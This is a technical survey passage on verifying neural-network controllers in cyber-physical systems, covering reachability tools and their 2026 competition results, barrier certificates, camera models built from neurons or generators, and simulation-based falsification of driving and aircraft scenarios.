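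A tool can bound a neural network's output by first bounding each neuron's output between two straight lines. The most common type of neuron, called a ReLU, outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z can be anywhere between −1 and 3, the output is never above the line 0.75(z + 1), which joins the two end points, and never below the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. The tool can adjust α to tighten the final bounds. If z can't change sign, the neuron behaves like a straight line and adds no error. Combining the lines layer by layer gives bounds for the whole network.

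Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, keep the link between the state x and the controller's output u by describing both with shared parameters. Write the starting set as x = 1.5 + 0.5a, where a is between −1 and 1. The controller's output is then u = −0.75 − 0.25a, and x + u = 0.75 + 0.25a, which again has the exact range [0.5, 1]. Half of the variation in x cancels because the same a appears in u. Polynomial zonotopes also allow terms such as a², so the sets can have curved edges.

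A Taylor model represents each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. With the linear bounds above, the state after one step would be 0.5x₀ + [−0.1, 0.1]. The method suits plants with nonlinear dynamics, such as a vehicle whose sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading. The tools JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models for the plant and other enclosures for the network.

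Any of these methods can leave sets that are too large for a proof. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into pieces, proves as many as it can, and splits the rest again. If the starting set in the example is split into [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2], even separate bounds on x and u give [0.25, 1] and [0.5, 1.25], which together cover less than [0, 1.5]. A tool can also split on a neuron by treating positive and negative z as separate cases, and the neuron then needs no approximation in either case. The number of pieces rises quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of six variables gives 64 pieces, and halving them again gives 4,096.

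### Results of the 2026 competition

In ARCH-COMP 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same server. The table gives times in seconds for three of the tools. "No proof" includes cases where a tool has no published result.

| Benchmark and requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring: stay within limits | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
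| Cart on a spring: reach a target (two networks) | 2.4, 4.7 | 5.9, 7.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Wheeled vehicle: reach a target | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum: stay within limits after 0.5 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum: wider limits | no proof | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum: narrower limits | violated | violated | violated |
| Airplane: stay within limits | violated | violated | violated |
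| Rotating body: avoid a region | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor: reach a height and hold it | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | no proof |
| Robot with an obstacle: ordinary training | 411.6 | 134.9 | no proof |
| Robot with an obstacle: training on sets | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Pole on a cart: balance after 8 s | smaller start only | no proof | no proof |

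The twelfth benchmark, on aircraft collision avoidance, has its own table below.

No tool was best on every problem. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took about half a minute. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor case only with the range of each of the six varying state variables reduced to a hundredth of its width. Finding a violation was usually quick, because one failing run is enough. The airplane, for example, broke its limits within seven control steps when every variable started at its highest value.

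How a network is trained can greatly affect how long a proof takes. The two robot networks are the same size and perform the same task, but one was trained on individual states and the other on small sets of states around them. Training on sets discourages abrupt changes in the network's output. CORA took about 180 times as long to complete the proof for the first network as for the second.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its output continuously, whereas in the benchmarks the output stays constant between updates. On this basis, immrax proved the cruise-control requirement in 0.12 seconds. For the single pendulum, it found a violation with continuous updates, while the other three tools proved the requirement with updates every 0.05 seconds, so a proof is valid only for the update timing that it models.

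### Why the networks are so small

Each of these networks has at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Tools that check a network in isolation attempt far larger ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters among its benchmarks, though some of the checks on it vary only a single pixel. A tool in that competition passes a set of inputs through the network once, whereas a tool checking a control loop has to do so at every control step, and the errors in each enclosure carry over to the next.

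In the pole-on-a-cart problem, the network acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, which makes 500 rounds. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that these frequent steps are why most tools fail on it. CORA obtained a proof by shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves 2.6% of the starting set by volume.

Docking has remained unsolved for another reason. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 + 0.002054 × d, where d is its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this formula, the only nonlinear requirement in the set. The fastest start is also very close to the limit. It is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403, so an enclosure that is 2% too large fails at once. JuliaReach proved the requirement for half the range of starting velocities, where the fastest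 start is only 0.198. Kresse and colleagues certified three docking controllers, but these were grid-based and they had trained and repaired them themselves, so the competition's network is still unproved.

Progress from year to year has mostly been in speed. The proved and unproved cases are essentially the same as in 2025, but JuliaReach's time fell from 232 seconds to 66 for the cart's limits and from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum.

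### A controller that picks one of nine advisories

In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the controller gives a pilot one of nine advisories every second: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, or a climb or descent at one of several strengths. It uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes three inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. The network outputs a score for each advisory, and the controller issues the one with the highest score.

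The scores vary smoothly with the state, but the advisory changes abruptly when one score overtakes another. Suppose that, over some set of states, "clear of conflict" scores between 0.50 and 0.54 and "climb" scores between 0.52 and 0.53, so either could win. Under "clear of conflict", the pilot's upward acceleration is at most 4 feet per second squared, but a new climb advisory requires at least 8. A single enclosure for both cases would include accelerations between 4 and 8, which neither advisory allows. Analyzing the two advisories separately avoids this, but each leads to a different network at the next step, where the analysis may have to branch again. CROWN-Reach avoids branching by checking at every step that one advisory wins for the whole set. CORA and JuliaReach needed special-purpose programs for this benchmark.

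Many advisories also let the pilot choose among three accelerations, so ten steps can involve up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The tools simplified the problem by always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Neither choice covers everything a pilot might do, because each acceleration also affects the later advisories.

The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's, which is descending towards it. The vertical distance must be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten steps. All the tools that tried a case agreed on the result, in less than half a second:

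| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

No network could have passed the last two rows, because the aircraft cannot always stop descending in time. Stopping a descent at speed v with upward acceleration a takes v²/(2a) feet. The strongest acceleration in the benchmark is 10.7 feet per second squared, so an aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second needs about 38 feet to stop. Even from 133 feet, that leaves only 95. At 25.5 feet per second, the aircraft needs about 30 feet, which leaves about 99 from a start at 129, still too little.

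The violation at 22.5 does depend on the network. With the weakest acceleration that an ordinary climb advisory allows, the aircraft needs 31 feet to stop, and it comes within 98 feet of the other aircraft. An immediate "strengthen climb" advisory, which allows only the strongest acceleration, would have kept them about 105 feet apart. None of these violations is a near mid-air collision, because after ten steps the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

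### Analysing the plant and the network together

Tools such as CROWN-Reach analyse the network and the plant with different methods and combine the results. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats both as a single calculation. Its tool, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear term of the plant, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, between two planes. The planes have the same form as the linear bounds on neurons, so software made for neural networks can also carry the bounds through the plant.

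By default, CLIPPER encloses the reachable states in a box after every step, which is fast but loses the relationships between variables. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER can compute tighter bounds that depend on the starting state and preserve those relationships across steps. It can also split the states at intermediate steps. In two tests with 96 pieces each, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

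Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 cases from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time. In this form, the next state is the current state plus its rate of change multiplied by the length of the step. Times are again in seconds:

| Case | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart on a spring: stay within limits | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 79.1 | 13.3 |
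| Rotating body | 3.5 | inconclusive |
| Robot: ordinary training | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Robot: training on sets | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Docking | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Cart on a spring: reach a target (two networks)* | 0.3, 0.1 | 17.3, 1.4 |
| Single pendulum* | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 14.6 | inconclusive |

*The requirement does not hold, so the time is for computing the reachable sets.

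CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 cases and CORA eight, more than any of the four other tools. Some of these were among the four cases in which there was nothing to prove. Of the eight requirements that hold, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five. CORA produced the smallest final set in six cases and CLIPPER in two. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was faster on the wheeled vehicle and the robot because the sets rotate as the vehicle turns, which causes wrapping in CLIPPER's boxes.

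CLIPPER never needed to split a neuron in these tests. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the wheeled vehicle's network had inputs that could change sign during the first pass. Most of the error came from the plant's equations, so progress on these benchmarks depends at least as much on better enclosures of the plant as on faster network analysis.

Results in discrete time don't carry over to the continuous system. The pendulum requirement and both of the cart's targets were proved in the 2026 competition, yet they fail in the discrete-time version. For the cart, the conversion to discrete time is probably the cause. A cart on a frictionless spring should keep swinging by the same amount, but with half-second steps the converted equations multiply its swing by 1.12 at each step, or by about three over ten steps. For the case in which the cart must stay within limits, the published settings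 give a one-second step. With that step, the cart would leave the limits by the third step whatever the controller did, so the tools presumably used a shorter one.

### Proofs for unlimited time

A reachability proof normally ends at a fixed time, such as the five seconds of the cruise-control benchmark. A barrier certificate has no time limit. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

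- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes it decrease.

A run can become unsafe only if B rises from zero or below to a positive value, and the third condition rules that out at all times. In a continuous version of the earlier example, x changes at the rate −0.5x, starts between 1 and 2, and is unsafe above 4 or below −4. The function B = x² − 9 is at most −5 at the start and at least 7 in the unsafe region. Its rate of change is 2x × (−0.5x) = −x², which is −9 where B is zero. B therefore meets the conditions, which proves the system safe without computing any reachable sets.

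With a network in the loop, the hard part is finding B. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, searched for one automatically, for a car that follows a straight path at constant speed:

1. Simulate some runs and fit a quadratic function that decreases along all of them.
2. Use a solver to look for a state at which the function doesn't decrease. If there is one, simulate a run from it, add this run to the others and fit again.
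3. Choose a level of the function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and have the solver confirm the separation.

The method worked for networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons. The average time was 55 seconds for 10 neurons, 746 for 300 and 153 for 1,000, so it depended more on how the solver performed than on network size. The car has only two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error. If the search finds no suitable function, the result is inconclusive, because a function of another form might still work.

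The conditions for a certificate concern the state at a single moment, so tools that verify networks in isolation can check them, even if B is a neural network. The competition described by Kaulen and colleagues includes neural network certificates with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

Reachability analysis can also give a proof for unlimited time. If one step takes a set of states to a set inside it, no later state can leave the original set. When the halving controller starts between −2 and 2, the next set is [−1, 1], which completes the proof. Bounding x and u separately would give [−3, 3], which is not inside [−2, 2], so the proof would fail. Kresse and colleagues obtained proofs of this type for five repaired cruise-control controllers, each within 200 steps.

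### When the controller receives an imperfect estimate

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives the exact state. If a perception component supplies an estimate instead, the proof has to hold for every estimate the controller might receive. Suppose the halving controller's estimate can be wrong by up to 0.4 in either direction. The next state is then 0.5x plus or minus 0.2, so the first set grows from [0.5, 1] to [0.3, 1.2]. A proof can then show only that x eventually stays within about 0.4 of zero, because a constant error of 0.4 would hold x at that distance.

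*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to nonlinear vehicles. It replaces the sensor and the perception component with a bounded error added to the true state, and assumes the worst possible error at every moment. The method works backwards from the end of the run to compute, for each state on a grid, how close these errors could bring the vehicle to failure within a time limit. The result is the set of all starting states from which some sequence of errors leads to a failure.

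In one test, Lin and colleagues used a version of the taxiing aircraft with runway edges 10 metres from the centre line, and set the error bounds from a network's errors on test images. An aircraft starting on the line was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With 99.7% coverage, the aircraft could leave the runway under the same controller, but some other steering settings remained safe. A controller that reacted too strongly to the position estimate over-corrected. One that reacted too strongly to the heading estimate could let the aircraft drift off the runway while its estimated heading looked correct.

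At 99.68% coverage, about one test image in 300 has an error outside the bounds. If the aircraft took one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include such an image, and the proof wouldn't apply to those runs. But the proof is very conservative within the bounds, because it covers the case where the error is the worst possible at every moment, and such sustained error is far more dangerous than one large error.

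The taxiing controller is a simple formula, but the second test used a neural network trained to imitate a conventional planner. The network steers a simulated lunar rover around obstacles. With the headlights off, the possible position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Lin and colleagues used a network-verification tool to bound the steering command for every state and error, then computed how long the rover could safely drive in the dark. The rover had to turn on its lights slightly earlier with the network than with the planner, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output are loose.

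Random testing of the planner, with 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. This is probably because random errors largely cancel out, while the dangerous errors keep pushing in the same direction.

A simpler rover test compared the method with NNV, a tool that moves sets through the loop and draws a box around them at every step. For a time limit of half a second, the region that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's, and for 2.5 seconds it was 3.2 times as large, as expected from the wrapping effect. The grid method avoids this growth, but it has numerical errors and becomes impractical with many state variables. With 101 points per variable, the aircraft's three variables need about a million grid points, and the quadrotor's twelve would need about 10²⁴.

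## Can a proof include the camera?

To allow for imperfect perception, Lin and colleagues replaced the camera and the perception network with an error bound measured on test images. To prove something about the network itself, a tool has to pass sets of images through it. A requirement such as "stay within 10 metres of the centre line" concerns positions, so the proof also needs a model of which images the camera can produce from each position.

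Nobody has a formal description of the real images that correspond to each position, so researchers use simplified models of the camera. A limit on pixel changes is a poor substitute for such a model. *Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so a limit loose enough to allow for that change would also allow almost any picture.

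### A camera made of neurons

In an ideal pinhole camera, a point x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears f·x/z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. With a focal length of 0.4 metres, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 10 millimetres from the centre when it is 800 metres ahead, and 20 millimetres when it is 400 metres ahead. Many proof tools accept only networks of ReLU neurons, which compute piecewise linear functions and so can't reproduce the division by z exactly.

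*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) avoids the division by describing the aircraft's state with the points in the image where the two ends of a runway edge appear, instead of with its altitude and distance. The camera model then only has to test, for each pixel, whether the line between those points crosses one of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the test compares the signs of pairs of numbers. ReLU neurons can do this exactly, because |a + b| − |a| − |b| is zero if a and b have the same sign and negative if their signs differ. For example, 3 and 1 give 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, while 3 and −1 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2.

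The result is a network that draws the runway, with weights calculated from the camera's specifications instead of learned from data. It needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 for both edges in a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image. The landing controller has only two layers of 128 neurons. When joined, the two networks map the aircraft's state directly to an action, and an ordinary verification tool can check the combination.

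Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 cubes. They used the equations of motion to work out how far the controller's command could differ from its value at the centre of a cube without breaking the requirement. Testing each limit took between half an hour and two hours. The verification tool then checked the network against the largest acceptable limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, checking all the cubes would take about 86 hours. The published timings cover 500 consecutive cubes and 100 random ones.

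Mitra and colleagues report that the controller met the requirement, but the requirement was undemanding. The aircraft only had to avoid one dangerous combination of position, altitude and pitch for two seconds (20 steps of 0.1 seconds). The limit let the commanded pitch rate differ by up to 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second from its value at the centre of the cube. The camera model draws only two lines, with no image noise, and the researchers note that a different environment needs a new model.

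### Positions that give the same picture

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, model the camera and the scene separately. Their scenes consist of coloured triangles, as in computer graphics. As the camera moves, the image stays the same until a triangle's corner crosses into another pixel. The camera positions that produce the same image form an image-invariant region, and the controller gives the same command throughout that region.

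The tool splits the starting area into image-invariant regions, runs the network once on each region's picture, and moves the whole region according to the command. It then splits the moved regions and repeats, checking for collisions along the way. Each run of the network covers infinitely many positions, and the tool never has to analyse the network's internal structure.

The difficulty is the number of regions. Habeeb and colleagues describe a camera with a 35-millimetre lens and 1,920 pixels across. At a distance of 100 metres, one pixel covers 3.7 centimetres, so moving the camera sideways that far always carries a corner into the next pixel. If 100 corners at that distance change pixels at different points in the movement, they divide the 3.7 centimetres into pieces that average less than 0.4 millimetres. Vertical and forward movement divide the space further. Mitra and colleagues report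 that, in tests with a simulated drone that follows a road, the scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and the largest scene took about an hour.

A later paper, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024), represents many pictures with one "interval image", which stores a range of colours for each pixel. If a pixel shows dark road (brightness 60) from some positions and a white line (brightness 250) from others, its range is 60 to 250. Existing tools can bound the network's output over all these ranges. But the ranges treat each pixel separately, so they also include pictures that no position produces, such as a road whose line is missing or twice as wide. If the network could give several commands and one of them might lead to a collision, the algorithm splits the region and tries again. The method worked on scenes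 with tens of thousands of edges.

Both methods account for every picture the modelled camera can take in the modelled scene, but the models are simple. The camera always faces the same way, the vehicle is a point that changes velocity instantly, and the colours in the scene never change.

### A network that generates the images

A real runway has skid marks and changing light, which are hard to describe with triangles. Katz and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce the images. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that are hard to tell from the originals, while a second network learns to tell them apart.

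The generator ĝ replaces the camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, s, and two random numbers, z, which stand for everything else that affects the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. For the proof, they trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator. Joining it to the controller n gives

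u = n(ĝ(s, z)),

which has four inputs instead of the controller's 128.

They then divided the states into 16,384 cells, each spanning 17 centimetres across the runway and about half a degree of heading. For each cell, a verification tool bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed z, and reachability analysis followed the aircraft from cell to cell. The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn.

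Because z can take any allowed value at every step, the proof covers every possible sequence of generated images. This includes runs in which perception errors repeat or push in the same direction throughout. Unlike the Markov chains described earlier, this proof needs no assumption about how errors follow one another.

### Several time steps in one network

Following a system from cell to cell introduces a rounding error. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) studied this error in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, using a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle and whose camera produces images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a 100 by 100 grid, so each cell covers 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. The controller acts 20 times a second.

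A car in the farthest and slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but if it starts at the near edge, that is enough to enter the next cell. The analysis then treats every state in that cell as reachable, including those at its near edge and those with the full speed of 0.3 metres per second. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle. The real car would cover less than 1.5 metres in that time, even without braking.

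Cai and colleagues reduce this error by "unrolling" the loop. They join the generator, the controller and the equations of motion for two or three successive steps into one large network, and round to cells only at the end. Two steps were enough to prove the farthest and slowest cell safe.

The table below gives the number of cells, out of 10,000, for two common types of image network. A cell counts as unsafe if any of 5,000 simulated runs from it ended in a crash.

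| Network and updates per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

Slower updates made the car slightly worse at stopping but much easier to verify, because the car moved farther between roundings. A proof holds only for the update rate it models, so a designer might have to choose between better braking and a more complete proof.

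For the taxiing aircraft, unrolling two steps gave a tighter set of states in which the aircraft finally remains, with 240 cells instead of the 661 from the method of Katz and colleagues. Part of the reduction came from keeping the state and the steering command linked, which cut the set to 383 cells even with a single step.

These gains require much more computing time. For the aircraft, the time rose from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 hours with two. Three steps of the braking problem took 374 hours of GPU time with the convolutional network and 3,609 hours with the transformer. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially if the system had more than two state variables.

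Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER, their tool from the previous section, to the 3,868 undecided cells in the first row. It proved 1,116 of them safe in 120 hours on a newer graphics processor and left 2,752 undecided. Most of the new proofs, apparently 1,105, needed no analysis of the network. The controller can't command negative braking, and the car loses a little speed at every step even when the brakes are off, so a cell is safe if the car would coast to a halt before reaching the obstacle. These proofs hold for any camera image, so they don't depend on the generator. Analysing the network with the generator proved only about 11 more cells safe.

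### How much variety do the random inputs allow?

A proof that uses a generator covers only the images the generator can produce from the values of z that the tool considers. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with both random numbers in z between −1 and 1. Values near the limits often produced flawed images, so they restricted the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8. This range keeps 64% of the possible pairs, and its images matched the simulator's about as well as those from the full range.

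The range in the braking test is far narrower. The generator has four random inputs, which the published design draws from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each. A standard normal number falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and four independent ones all fall in it about four times in a billion. The images in the proof are therefore close to a single typical picture for each distance. The experiment shows that the method can handle larger networks, but it provides little evidence about how the car would brake for vehicles that look different. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges and more random inputs will require further improvements.

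Some methods restrict what the generator has to learn. Mitra and colleagues describe one that takes the ideal sensor reading from a simulator or physics and learns only the noise from real data. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses generative models based on geometry to estimate position and orientation. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) does the verification on a compressed representation of the images instead of the pixels.

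### Comparing the generator with collected images

Katz and colleagues test their generator with a measure they call recall, which differs from a classifier's recall. For each collected image o with a known state s, they find the closest image that the generator can make for that state:

d(o) = minimum over z of ‖ĝ(s, z) − o‖.

The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Recall is the share of collected images for which d is at most a chosen limit r. A verification tool does the search, so it finds the closest image to within a small tolerance.

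A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels differ by 1/√128, about 9% of the range from black to white. In most of the images, the difference was spread over the whole picture.

The measure is good at detecting a poor generator. Katz and colleagues trained two simplified generators, one of which produced only images of the gaps between the centre-line dashes, and its distances were clearly larger. For the generator they used in the proof, the worst match was an image near the limit of the state range, where the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle.

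Even with high recall, the proof may not cover the collected images. The generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly, and a network can respond differently to two nearly identical images. Katz and colleagues found that the controller's estimates had similar errors on generated and simulator images, and that nine test runs with each kind followed similar paths. These results are encouraging, but they are evidence from testing. To cover collected images, the proof would have to include every image within distance r of a generated one. Recall would then be the share of collected images that the proof covers. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

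They also measured recall on the 10,000 images used for training, which favours the generator. New images would be a fairer test. If 10,000 independent new images were all within r, we could be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of images from the same conditions are farther away. An aircraft that takes one image a second could still take about one such image an hour.

Even that figure applies only to the conditions in which the tester collected the images. The experiment used a simulated 200-metre stretch, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to later work. If none of the collected images shows standing water or another aircraft on the runway, recall can be 100% even if the generator can't produce images of either.

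## How are failures found and counted in simulation?

The proofs in the last two sections cover small networks and simplified cameras. A simulator can run the complete system with its full-size networks, but each run covers only one course of events. Testers use simulators to find failures and to estimate how often they occur, which require different methods. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) divides the search for failures into falsification, which looks for any run that breaks a requirement, and most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failing run with the highest probability.

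A search for failures can't also supply the failure rate, because it deliberately picks scenarios likely to cause failures. The share of its runs that fail therefore depends on the search as well as on the system.

### Searching for the lowest margin

Falsification usually works by minimising the satisfaction margin, which is negative when a run breaks the requirement. The tester lists what may vary, such as the starting speeds and the moment when the car ahead brakes, and gives each item a range. A program then repeats three steps:

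1. Choose a value for each item and simulate the run.
2. Compute the margin.
3. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise choose new values, mostly close to those that gave low margins.

Suppose the margin is 12 metres when the car ahead brakes after two seconds and 5 metres when it brakes after three. The program would probably try four seconds next. Many programs also sometimes accept a larger margin, so that they don't get stuck at a local minimum. A successful search gives engineers a failing run that they can replay. If the search reaches its computing limit first, the result is inconclusive, because the search may have missed a failure.

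In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) examined whether learned controllers make this search harder. They used models of an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. Each model had one version with a conventional controller and one with a network trained by trial and error. S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool, made 30 searches for each of eight requirements, with up to 300 simulations per search. It found violations of seven requirements with the conventional controllers and of five with the learned ones, although a table in the paper gives eight and six.

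Fewer violations could mean that the learned controllers are safer. The steam condenser allows a clearer comparison because both the conventional and learned controllers can violate its requirement. With the conventional controller, every search found a violation, in 0.2 seconds on average. With four differently trained networks, the average ranged from 59 to 86 seconds, and between one and six of the 30 searches found no violation. Some of the extra time may come from simulating a larger model.

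Proof methods can shorten the search. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) consider control programs that can take different branches at each step. Two branches at each of 20 steps give over a million possible sequences. Their tool groups the sequences, computes guaranteed bounds on each group's margin, discards the groups whose margin can't be negative, and runs falsification on the rest. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find violations by up to 98%. The bounds depend on a neural network that approximates the plant, so the engineer has to supply a limit on that network's error.

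### Searching only where perception matters

A camera makes falsification much harder. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, far too many to search directly. The margin also gives little warning of a misclassification, because it can jump from clearly positive to strongly negative when one label changes.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, deal with this by analysing the car and the classifier separately. Their example is an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on an image classifier. The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero. The starting speed can be anything up to 40 miles per hour and the starting distance anything up to 60 metres. The method has five steps:

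1. Assume that the classifier is always right, and simulate the system to find which combinations of speed and distance are safe.
2. Assume that it is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Only here can the classifier decide the outcome.
4. Generate pictures for these distances and find some that the real classifier gets wrong.
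5. Simulate the complete system with those pictures and check the requirement.

Images are unnecessary for combinations that fail even with perfect perception, because these failures come from a fault in the braking system or a situation in which no braking could help.

For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues described each picture by three numbers: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 test pictures evenly over the possible values and fitted a simple function to the results, to predict where else the classifier would fail. AlexNet, an early image network, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. Here are some results of the fifth step:

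| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Picture | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | dim, car in the middle, missed | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | dim, car in the middle, missed | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | dim, car on the right, recognised | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | dim, car in the middle, missed | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | dim, car on the left, recognised | 12.41 |
| 28 | 50 | missed | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | missed | 7.40 |

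In the last two rows the misclassification is harmless, presumably because the radar leaves the car enough time to stop. Inception-v3, a newer network, missed a car in one picture, although it classified the similar pictures around it correctly. This error was also harmless, because the missed car was only 4.88 metres away, where the system uses radar and ignores the classifier. In a test of accuracy alone, it would count as an interesting rare failure.

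The search can miss failures in at least two ways. All the pictures show a car on the same desert road, so the three numbers leave out most of what a camera records. The two extreme assumptions also leave out classifiers whose labels keep changing, as happened in the Tempe crash. For some systems, changing labels could be more dangerous than a classifier that is always wrong.

In a second test, a small network had to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. It was right on 95% of its validation images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misclassified images. When the researchers ran the simulation, most of these images led to a collision.

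### Describing scenarios in code

Searching for failures requires first defining which scenarios are possible. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes four levels of detail for scenarios, which originated in the PEGASUS project. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing". An abstract scenario formally states the relations between the road users, a logical one gives ranges for the numerical values, and a concrete one fixes every value.

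Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes to simulate. A Scenic program assigns a probability to every possible arrangement of a scene, including ranges for distances and timings. VerifAI, a companion tool, draws scenes from the program, runs them in a simulator and records the margins. Mitra and colleagues list driving, aircraft taxiing, drones and indoor robots among its applications.

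Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote a Scenic program in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and then continues. Every value in these ranges is equally likely. The requirement is

G (distance > 2.5 metres),

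measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a small violation can be a near miss or a collision, depending on the direction.

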